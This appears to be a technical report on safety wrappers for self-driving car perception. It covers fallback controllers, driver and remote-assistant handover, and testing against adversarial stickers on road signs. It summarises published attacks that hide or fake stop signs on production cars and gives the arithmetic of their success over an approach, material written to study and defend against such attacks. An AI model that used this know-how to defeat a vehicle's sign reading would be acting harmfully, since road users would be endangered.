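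These results rest on assumed weather, grip and model errors, and the simulation included no attacks. The designs also require very low error rates. The stricter threshold here is one in a million, while the lowest error rate the earlier study could guarantee for sign reading was 0.72%, or 7,200 times as high. To show that a model meets that threshold at 99.9% confidence, engineers would need about 6.9 million independent test images without a single error. A car that depends on several uncertain values also has to divide the accepted risk among them, so it falls back on worst-case values more often.

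Using the full range of values could still help with signs. Suppose the wrapper assigns a probability of 0.5% to a 20 limit, 90% to a 30 limit and 9.5% to a 50 limit. If the designer accepts a 1% chance that the true limit is lower than the chosen one, the car can use 30. If the designer accepts only 0.1%, perhaps near a school, the car has to use 20.

Designers could misuse this flexibility by defining so many special situations that each one seems to need little protection. Groß and colleagues quote a clause in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, that forbids this.

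### Switching to a simpler controller

When the wrapper flags more than one reading as suspect, it can switch to different driving software. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally drives the car. A simple controller can do less, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A switch keeps checking whether the simple controller could still bring the car to safety, and hands control to it before that becomes impossible.

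Suppose a car at 50 mph approaches a stationary queue, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 50 metres to stop, plus 11 metres if the changeover takes half a second. The switch therefore has to act at least 61 metres from the queue, even if the advanced controller's plan might be better.

The collision check that can veto a vision-language model's plan is a limited version of this idea. Groß and colleagues also mention a related design that combines the output of normal perception with a verified but lower-performance safety path. They note that the design doesn't specify which uncertainty information the parts exchange or how the system uses it. An engineer would have to settle both before building it.

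Simplex suits hazards that the simple controller can detect with its own sensors, such as a stationary car on radar. It offers little protection against altered signs. A controller that only keeps its lane and distance will drive past a hidden stop sign, and one that reads signs with the same camera may make the same mistake as the advanced controller. A simple controller could instead stop at every stop sign on the map, but it would still miss hidden signs that the map doesn't include.

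### Finding a safe place to stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre is seldom the right response to one doubtful sign, because the car can still steer and detect other vehicles. It is more appropriate when the wrapper can no longer rely on the car's perception in general, for example because somebody has taped over the sensors.

On English motorways, the danger of stopping depends on where the vehicle stops. National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* (2024) found that 4% of collisions on England's motorways and main roads involved stopped vehicles. From 2018 to 2022, one in 18 people killed on motorways died because a vehicle was on, or pulling onto or off, a hard shoulder, the strip beside the traffic lanes where drivers can stop in an emergency. No deaths resulted from vehicles using emergency areas, the separate stopping places on motorways that use the hard shoulder for traffic.

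Between 2016 and 2020, crashes involving a stopped vehicle killed or seriously injured 0.19 people per hundred million vehicle miles on motorways without a hard shoulder, compared with 0.09 on conventional motorways, according to The Independent. These rates are per mile driven by all traffic, so they don't give the risk of a single stop. Motorways without a hard shoulder had the lower rate for collisions of all types.

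A driverless car that can still steer safely should continue at reduced speed to an exit or an emergency area, and use the hard shoulder if it can't get that far. It should stop in a traffic lane only as a last resort. If the wrapper flags all the cameras as unreliable, even a short drive to the hard shoulder may be riskier than braking in the lane. Designers need to work out in advance how far the car can travel on its remaining sensors.

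### What needless braking costs

Several investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) give a rough idea of s, the harm from stopping needlessly. None of them concerned an attack.

Tesla drivers complained that their cars suddenly slowed on fast roads with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, or about one report for every 27 cars. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

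Emergency braking in Hondas had worse results. For certain CR-V and Accord models, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to needless braking. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second investigation, of the Honda Insight and Passport. Honda suggested some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many customers said dealers had called the braking normal or could not reproduce it.

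The robotaxi company Zoox had the most serious record for its size. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that its vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries, although the recall covered only 258 vehicles. All four collisions involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives examples of possible triggers for the hard braking, such as a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crossing. Braking hard puts the motorcyclist at greater risk. Zoox corrected the fault with a software update.

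| Vehicles | What the car did | Reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Slowed while on cruise control | About 25,900 | None identified |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Emergency braking | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA, plus other reports | 47 possibly related |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | 475 | 3 alleged |
| Zoox driverless vehicles | Unexpected hard braking | – | 4 |

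The rows are not directly comparable, because many of the figures come from complaints and the vehicles covered different distances. Still, they suggest that s depends heavily on how hard the car brakes and who is behind it. The Tesla drivers could also cancel the braking, which a passenger in a driverless car usually can't do. A wrapper should therefore check the gap behind the car before braking for a doubtful sign, and brake gently at first if there is room.

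Software changes can reduce needless braking. In early 2022, Tesla issued two updates aimed at the problem. NHTSA received 45 reports about the Teslas in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some of the needless braking coincided with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This suggests that a second sensor can filter out false obstacles, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

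### The traffic cones in Denver

People can also cause needless stops on purpose without fooling the perception model. In Denver, a man has repeatedly used his car and traffic cones to trap Waymo's driverless taxis and thrown eggs at them. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police link him to at least 30 incidents since Waymo launched its service there in September 2026. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the taxis treat cones as marking areas they must not enter.

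The cones were real, so a wrapper that checked whether the model had recognised them correctly would have found nothing wrong. The man was exploiting the car's response, and anyone who has seen a car stop for a cone can do the same without knowing anything about machine learning.

The stop-sign rule treats p as a fixed property of the place, but false signs and pointless cones will become more common if people learn that they always work. A threshold of 0.999 means that almost any convincing fake stop sign will stop the car at an ordinary junction. Stopping is the right decision for each car, but it makes the whole fleet easy to obstruct.

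Waymo had to take cars out of service for cleaning in Denver, and Tangermann puts the total cost so far at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe the man had committed a crime, because there was no damage, but officials were still looking for a legal way to stop him. Designers therefore can't count on the law to deter this kind of obstruction, which would be much more serious if the person outside wanted to harm a passenger.

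Making the cars more likely to ignore cones would be a dangerous remedy. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

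A better approach is to keep the stop and improve what the car does next. A stationary car has time to check for workers or a planned closure and look for a clear way out. It could then reverse or turn round slowly if there is room, or ask a remote operator for help. Choosing at random whether to obey a cone would send some cars into real roadworks, although it would also make the trick less reliable.

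### Systems that cannot stop, or cannot stay silent

An aircraft in flight can't stop to wait for better evidence. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a rejected output in an aerospace system must not trigger a complete shutdown, so the rest of the system has to keep working without it. If the wrapper rejects the output of a camera that helps an aircraft find the runway, the aircraft might continue for a few seconds on its motion sensors, switch to radio guidance, or climb away and try again. The designers have to provide what each option needs in advance, such as a second source of guidance or enough fuel.

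Trains can usually stop when the wrapper rejects an output, but withholding the output could make a working component look faulty. Khokhar and colleagues explain that components of traditional railway systems exchange messages in regular cycles. If a component sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as broken. The wrapper should therefore send an explicit "output rejected" message. This is also good practice in cars, because it lets the planning software distinguish a rejected sign from an empty road or a failed camera.

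### After the event: logs, fleet warnings and repairs

The wrapper should record the response it chose and the evidence it used, including the image, the model's output, the uncertainty estimate, the car's position and speed, and the gap to the vehicle behind. Crash reports alone aren't enough. In the Zoox investigation, one of the four collisions did not meet the criteria for mandatory crash reports. Zoox also gave NHTSA information about its hard braking events, which it had identified by criteria such as the rate of deceleration.

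If the wrapper recorded only the readings it rejects, it would miss the most successful attacks, because those pass its checks. It also has reason to save the images behind an accepted reading when the driver presses the accelerator right after the car brakes for a sign, though drivers sometimes override correct braking too.

One car's record can also protect the cars behind it. On English motorways, when radar detects a stopped vehicle, overhead signs automatically warn drivers of a reported obstruction while an operator checks the alert. Similarly, after one car in a fleet reports a suspicious sign, the others could automatically approach it with more care, but they should ignore the sign only after a person has examined the images. Otherwise, one mistaken report could make every car in the fleet run a genuine stop sign.

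That check is easy to justify. With m = 1,000 and s = 1, a false stop sign that stops 1,000 cars does as much harm as one car running a real stop sign. A false sign on a busy street could stop that many cars within a day.

The operator should also report the sign to the road authority for repair, with its position and a photograph. Reports are particularly useful for hidden signs, where the map shows a stop sign but passing cars no longer detect one. The authority can send someone to look without knowing whether the cause is an attack, a storm or an overgrown hedge. Until the sign is fixed, a fleet warning can make the cars stop there anyway.

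## Handing control to a human

A car may still need a person's help after its automatic response. In driver assistance, that person is the supervising driver, who remains responsible under the UN rules for these systems, published on EUR-Lex. In conditional automation, the driver may be reading or watching a film when the request comes. A driverless car may be able to contact a remote assistant, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and advises the driving software.

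Regulators call the car's request to the driver a "transition demand". Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines it as a demand that the person in charge take control by the end of a transition period, which starts when the car issues the demand.

### Fifty metres before the sign

Suppose the camera first reads a sign at 50 metres. The car reaches the sign in 4.5 seconds at 25 mph and in 1.7 seconds at 65 mph. A stop sign leaves the driver less time, because the car has to stop by the time it reaches the sign. From 25 mph, stopping at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes about 21 metres, so braking has to begin within 2.6 seconds of the first reading.

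Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the road event that called for a takeover, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups and conditions, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 65 mph, a driver with the mean takeover time would start to act a full second after passing the sign. At 25 mph, the same driver would start braking slightly too late to stop at the sign.

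Many drivers need longer than the mean time to take control. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could be much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from the extreme cases. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and likewise warn that a time limit based on the mean could endanger slower drivers.

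Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which shows more directly what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | 0.29 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | 1.19 s longer* |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s longer |
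| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | 1.41 s shorter* |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Laboratory studies may underestimate takeover times because participants get frequent practice. In a Delft University of Technology experiment described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant received nine takeover requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started driving. An owner might go months without a request. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars, and Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

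### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is happening. Researchers therefore distinguish between when the driver looks up, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the last of these, typically when the driver turns the steering wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time drivers need to get physically ready changes little between situations, perhaps because it is mostly a reflex.

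A driver can respond deliberately and still make the wrong movement. According to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers in one earlier study reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, but most safely and with the least strain with seven. In another study, drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds' warning. In a simulator study, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better awareness responded faster, but another measured factor had more effect on how well they took over.

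Takeover speed can be a misleading measure of whether a driver is ready. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* describes a study for Britain's Department for Transport in which phone users often kept using the phone even as they started to drive. They took control faster than other participants but "may not have fully understood the driving actions required". Zhang and colleagues found instead that handheld devices slowed people down. The phone users in the British study may have been faster because they didn't put the phone away first.

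### The ten-second transition period

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation. It currently gives the driver ten seconds after an alert to take control, more than three times the mean takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that concluded ten seconds was adequate and another that concluded anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

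In ten seconds, a car travels about 112 metres at 25 mph and 291 metres at 65 mph. The wrapper would therefore have to alert the driver long before the 50-metre point, possibly before the camera has read the sign. Late requests are a problem even in ordinary lane keeping. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left the lane.

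A single doubtful sign needs an automatic response first, such as keeping the previous speed limit or slowing down. A handover is appropriate when perception remains unreliable, for example when dirt covers the camera or the car enters a region whose signs the model reads badly. The wrapper could request a handover after rejecting its readings of three of the last five signs. If it normally rejects 7% of readings and the rejections are independent, it will reject at least three out of five only about 0.3% of the time. In practice, rejections will cluster in fog or after a sensor fault, which is when a handover makes sense.

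The system still has to drive the car during the transition period. The regulation's introduction, as reproduced by MarkLines, requires the system to manage all situations while it is active, including failures. If the wrapper no longer trusts the cameras at 65 mph, something else has to keep the car in its lane for nearly 300 metres. A designer who relies on handover must therefore show that the remaining sensors can do this. Slowing down early reduces the distance the car covers before the driver is ready.

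### What a person can add

People can often still read an altered sign, such as Eykholt's stop sign with stickers, though McAfee's taped speed limit sign might have misled some of them too. People make different mistakes from a perception model, so they are a useful check, but a designer can't assume they are always right.

A supervising driver may also be the only protection against a hidden stop sign that the map doesn't include, because nothing triggers the wrapper's alarm in that case. A driver who is allowed to look away doesn't provide this protection, since without an alarm nothing prompts them to look up.

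After an alarm, the driver may not know which sign caused it. At 65 mph, a person who looks up two seconds after the first reading will have already passed the sign. Someone who looks up sooner could still pick the wrong sign if there are several. The driver may also trust the number on the dashboard, especially if they didn't see the sign. If the wrapper flags a reading of 85 mph as suspect, it should therefore remove the number from the display or mark it as uncertain.

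### How often the alarm would sound

Suppose a driver passes 100 signs a day, the detector wrongly flags one unaltered sign in 1,000, and one sign in 100,000 is altered. The driver would get a false alarm about every ten days but would meet an altered sign only about once in 1,000 days, after about 100 false alarms.

A wrapper that rejected 7% of all readings would interrupt this driver seven times a day if every rejection led to a takeover request. Many of those rejections would be justified, because the model had misread the sign. But a driver who looks up and finds an ordinary road may still treat the requests as false alarms.

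Liang and colleagues cite research showing that drivers can mistake a correct takeover request for a false alarm if it comes too early, which is dangerous if they don't respond. They conclude that more warning time improves takeovers only up to a point, and propose that the car predict how long each driver needs in a given situation and add a safety margin. An attacker could exploit any such system by causing harmless alarms until the driver stopped responding.

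No published experiment seems to have tested how drivers respond to months of alarms about doubtful signs, and short simulator sessions can't easily do so. In the Delft experiment, every request came with a collision ahead, so participants had no reason to learn to ignore it. A useful test would mix a few necessary requests with many unnecessary ones over several weeks, and measure how many people still looked up, how quickly, and whether they then made the right decision. Until such results exist, designers have good reason to keep most rejections silent.

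### What the message should say

The evidence on how to deliver a takeover request is stronger than the evidence on its wording. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over much faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual message alone. The newer *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies. It associates alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with 14.8% shorter times. The 64.7% figure seems high, since Zhang and colleagues found that requests shortened takeover times by an average of only 0.58 seconds compared with no request. Both reviews still support using an alert.

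When the car issues a transition demand, UN Regulation No. 157 also requires it to suspend any built-in screen the driver is using for something other than driving. This removes one distraction and makes the alert harder to miss. It doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand, which was the main problem in the British study.

No experiment appears to have compared different wordings for a warning about a doubtful sign, but the British study suggests that the message should tell the driver what to do as well as demand control. "Take over" doesn't tell the driver why or what to look for. "Speed limit unknown, check signs" is more useful if the car can continue safely in the meantime. If the cameras have failed, "Cameras unreliable, steer now" tells the driver what to do and that the problem isn't limited to one sign. Even short messages take time to read or hear, so better wording can't fix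 a handover that begins 1.7 seconds before the sign.

### Advice from a remote assistant

Remote assistants have a better chance of resolving a single doubtful sign, because the car can often slow down or stop before it sends them the image. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and six other companies described how their remote staff work. Only Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely, as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. At the other six companies, staff give information, approve a plan or suggest a path, and the car's software decides whether it can follow the advice safely.

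A Waymo car requests help when it encounters something ambiguous, and the next available assistant with the right training replies. Staff don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad.

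The assistant also has to look at the scene and choose an answer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", without giving a figure or a worst case. Most of the time, the car resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo says it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions in real time. At 65 mph, a car that first read a sign at 50 metres would pass it before even a three-second answer arrived.

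For a wrapper, the time until somebody answers and the number of requests matter more than the signal's travel time, although travel time gets more public attention. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticises average one-way delays, which range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds depending on the company. Such delays could be dangerous for remote driving, but they matter much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

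Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo had passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do that if it detects a cyclist in the suggested path, but it has much less basis for rejecting bad advice when its reading of a sign is already uncertain. The wrapper could require a second assistant to agree before the car ignores a possible stop sign, though this would take longer.

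The human assistant also views the scene through the car's cameras, so tape over the lens or an infrared pattern can spoil the picture for both the model and the person. Sending several images taken from different distances would help with glare or a passing lorry, but not with a fault that affects every image.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog and slowed the replies.

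Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities commission that requests began to far exceed the normal volume at about 5 p.m., and that some cars stood at junctions while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total overstates the effect of the backlog because it also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers.

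*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks many more went unrecorded.

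Assistants who could easily handle ordinary demand can fall far behind when many cars have the same problem at once. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait more than four minutes.

Doubtful signs could cause a similar surge of requests. Snow might cover the signs across a city, or a software update might make every wrapper more cautious. An altered sign on a busy street could prompt a request from every car that passes. The wrapper should let a car proceed without waiting for an answer if the car can do so safely. After stopping for a doubtful stop sign, for example, the car could check for traffic and continue.

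The operator can also group requests that have the same cause. Waymo says it can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. It says it has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. A similar system for signs could send one set of images to an assistant and share the answer with every car that approaches the sign. That would save time but also spread any mistake, so the operator should have a second person check the answer before cars use it to ignore a sign.

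When some robotaxis block others, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed during the blackout, somebody has to decide the order in which the cars move. An assistant who advises each car separately may tell one to move before there is room for it, so faster answers would not necessarily clear the jam.

### When nobody takes over

Under UN Regulation No. 157, the system must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond properly to a transition demand, so the wrapper needs a minimal risk manoeuvre ready before it requests a handover. The regulation is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 that would, among other things, require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approves their vehicles.

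In driver assistance, the driver's legal responsibility does not ensure that the car slows down if they ignore a warning. EU rules published on EUR-Lex exempt fully automated vehicles from monitoring whether a driver is available.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office, so companies largely set their own rules for unanswered requests. In a set of company letters, Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if nobody replies, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional says a car stays stopped if remote staff can't resolve the problem, and the company may send someone to help. Zoox says its vehicles can pull over without advice, and that it makes fewer robotaxis available if its remote staff become too busy.

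California has banned Waymo from freeways until the company provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The ban took effect on November 11 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Adding remote assistants alone would not meet this condition, because they can't correct a car that misreads a construction zone and never sends a request for help.

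## Testing the wrapper on the whole vehicle

An attack that fools a perception model in the laboratory may have no effect on a car, because the car combines many readings before it reacts. The attack can also work better on a car than the laboratory result suggests. Engineers therefore have to test the wrapper on the complete vehicle, including the sign memory, fallbacks and brakes.

### Four production cars on a car park roof

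Wang and colleagues presented the largest published test of altered signs on production cars at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had agreed with the manufacturers to keep the cars anonymous, so they named five models but tested only four of them. The five were the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, which gave five pairs of car and sign type.

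Wang's team tried to hide the signs with three published sticker attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. The attacks came from Eykholt's team (2018), *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). None of these teams had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They made two versions of each attack, one designed against the detector YOLO v5 and one against Faster R-CNN. With five pairs of car and sign, the six versions gave 30 combinations.

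The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed every unaltered sign in every run.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

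| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the highest published rate failed on every car, although Jia's team had reported success against an unnamed production car. The attack with the lowest rate worked every time in one combination. Both successes were with stop signs and against the same car, the one that could read both types of sign. Wang's team reported them to the car's manufacturer. The published rates were therefore a poor guide to any particular car, and so is the 6.67% average, which combines one car with a serious weakness and three on which nothing worked.

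Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts every car the five brands sold, including those from the brand they did not test, and one brand may use different systems in different models. The tests also covered only bright daylight and attacks designed without access to the cars. No map would have included temporary signs on a car park roof, so the results do not show how well a map check would work.

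### How three of the cars remembered signs

To test the cars' memory, the team showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds. The fourth, which detected only stop signs, never retained the sign for even 20 seconds.

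Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why so many attacks failed. Their results support this only in part, because the car without the memory resisted all six attacks on it, while two attacks defeated a car that had the memory. Other differences between the cars, probably in their perception models, must also have affected the results.

### All the moments, or any one of them

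Suppose a car has m separate moments at which it could detect a sign and store it, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability f. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

- hiding attack: fᵐ, because the attack has to succeed every time
- appearing attack: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ, because it has to succeed only once

The table gives the results for ten moments.

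| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

The average success rate over all the images can therefore be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works on the first half of the approach and always works on the second. Its average is 50%, but against a car with this memory it never hides a real sign and always makes a false one appear.

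The number of moments depends on speed. If the car can detect a sign over a distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store the sign, then m = d / (v × t). With a distance of 50 metres and a storage time of one second, there are about 22 moments at 5 mph but only four or five at 25 mph. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment would hide the sign on 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. Wang's team drove at 5 mph for safety, but this probably made hiding attacks harder than they would be in traffic, so the 28 failures are weaker evidence of safety at ordinary speeds than they seem.

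#### Why the moments are not independent

The formulas assume that the attack's success at each moment is independent of its success at the others. But the sticker, the light and the perception model stay the same throughout the approach, and successive images of a sign are nearly identical, so a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. If the attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, a 90% success rate at each moment would hide the sign on 90% of approaches, not 35%. A 10% rate would make a false sign appear on 10% of approaches, not 65%. For real attacks, the rate probably falls between the two figures in each case.

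In the car tests, every combination gave the same result in all three runs, which also suggests that the outcome depended mainly on the sticker and the car, and little on chance.

Wang and colleagues allow for one kind of regularity by using a separate success rate for each range of distances. When they rebuilt the attack by Eykholt's team and tested it outdoors on the detector it was designed for, it hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8%, but the formula gave 6.6% for a whole approach.

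That 6.6% is an average over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from a twentieth of a second to one second. The researchers had to assume a range of storage times because they knew only that one second was long enough for the cars to store a sign. At 35 mph, the same measurements give about 20% if the car needs a full second to store a sign, and almost zero if it needs a twentieth of a second. A manufacturer knows its own storage time, so it can do this calculation much better.

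The formula also reversed the ranking of two attacks by Zhao's team. Counted by frame, their hiding attack was about three times as successful as their appearing attack on the model they were designed for. Over a whole approach, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. In a press release from UC Irvine (2025), Wang said the memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". Wang's team calculated this from research models and tested the production cars only with hiding attacks.

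### What the wrapper should let into the memory

The same arithmetic applies to the wrapper. Suppose a poster causes a false detection at all ten moments, and the wrapper has an independent 90% chance of rejecting each one. At least one false detection would still reach the memory on 65% of approaches, so a 90% catch rate per image would leave the car poorly protected.

The wrapper could instead wait for several detections before the car stores a sign. If it requires three detections in ten moments, an appearing attack with a 10% success rate at each moment works on only 7% of approaches instead of 65%. But the rule also makes real signs easier to hide. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each moment works on 93% of approaches instead of 35%, because one or two detections are no longer enough.

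A map can help with this tradeoff. The wrapper could accept a single detection where the map shows a stop sign and require three where it shows none. No such rule stops an attack that works at every moment, so the wrapper still needs its other checks.

The result of a misreading attack depends on whether the vehicle's software replaces its stored reading of a sign with each new one. If the software keeps the first reading, the vehicle uses that one, which it usually takes from far away. If new readings replace old ones, the vehicle follows the last speed limit it read before passing the sign. Wang and colleagues left these attacks for later work, but a manufacturer can look up the rule in its own software and concentrate its tests on the distance at which the vehicle takes the reading it uses.

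### What three runs can prove

An attack that fails three times in a row may still work quite often. If its true success rate is p, the chance of three failures is (1 − p)³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63.

At 95% confidence, three failures in three runs rule out only success rates above 63%, and three successes in three runs show only that the rate is above 37%. Further failures would lower the 63% limit, but slowly.

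| Runs without a single success | Highest true rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For large numbers of runs, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

Wang and colleagues say they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the results did not vary. That is true of the tests they had in mind, but the calculation above works without variation. They also point out that earlier studies of production cars tried each attack only once, and a single trial rules out only success rates above 95%.

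The researchers stopped at three runs per sign because testing all 14 signs that many times already took more than two hours per car, since somebody had to change the stickers and drive back to the start. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed during that time. A manufacturer can spread the runs over several days and compare only those done in similar light.

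Pooling runs from different tests to get a larger sample would be a mistake. The study's 28 unsuccessful combinations produced 84 failed runs, but three runs with the same sticker on the same car provide little information about another sticker. A statement about cars in general would be based on a sample of four cars.

### A test procedure for the wrapper

Before the first test, the engineers should freeze the software version and write down which results would count as a failure. Otherwise they may be tempted to change the failure criteria after seeing the results. They also need a set of signs and images that nobody used to design the wrapper.

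The tests below start with attacks and end with the car's behaviour in traffic. The results of each test should include both the residual error and the rejection rate.

#### Adaptive tests

A team that did not build the wrapper should attack it with full knowledge of the model, the checks, the thresholds and the memory rule. Testing only with published attacks would repeat the mistake behind many detectors that later failed. The team should try separately to make the wrapper accept a wrong reading and to make it reject a genuine sign, a goal that is easy to overlook.

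Digital tests take few resources, so the team can run thousands of cases to find the weakest points. It then has to confirm the most dangerous results with printed signs on a closed track, at ordinary speeds and in different light. It should also test an unaltered sign and a sign with plain patches, the same size as the adversarial ones, under the same conditions. The plain patches are needed because, as D'Urso and colleagues point out, a drop in confidence may come from covering part of the sign rather than from the pattern.

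If the attacks fail, the report should state how much time, computing power and access the team had, because a week without success is much weaker evidence than six months.

#### Worn and unusual genuine signs

The next test uses signs that nobody has attacked, including signs that are faded, bent, dirty or half hidden by leaves, signs with old stickers or graffiti, electronic signs, roadworks signs and signs from other regions. Engineers can collect them from the images that the fleet saves when the wrapper rejects a reading, but they also need a random sample of images from accepted readings. Otherwise the collection would leave out signs that the wrapper wrongly trusted.

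Testers should report the results separately for each type of sign. A wrapper that rejects 2% of all signs may be rejecting half of the temporary signs at roadworks, and the average would not show this.

#### Long runs to count false alarms

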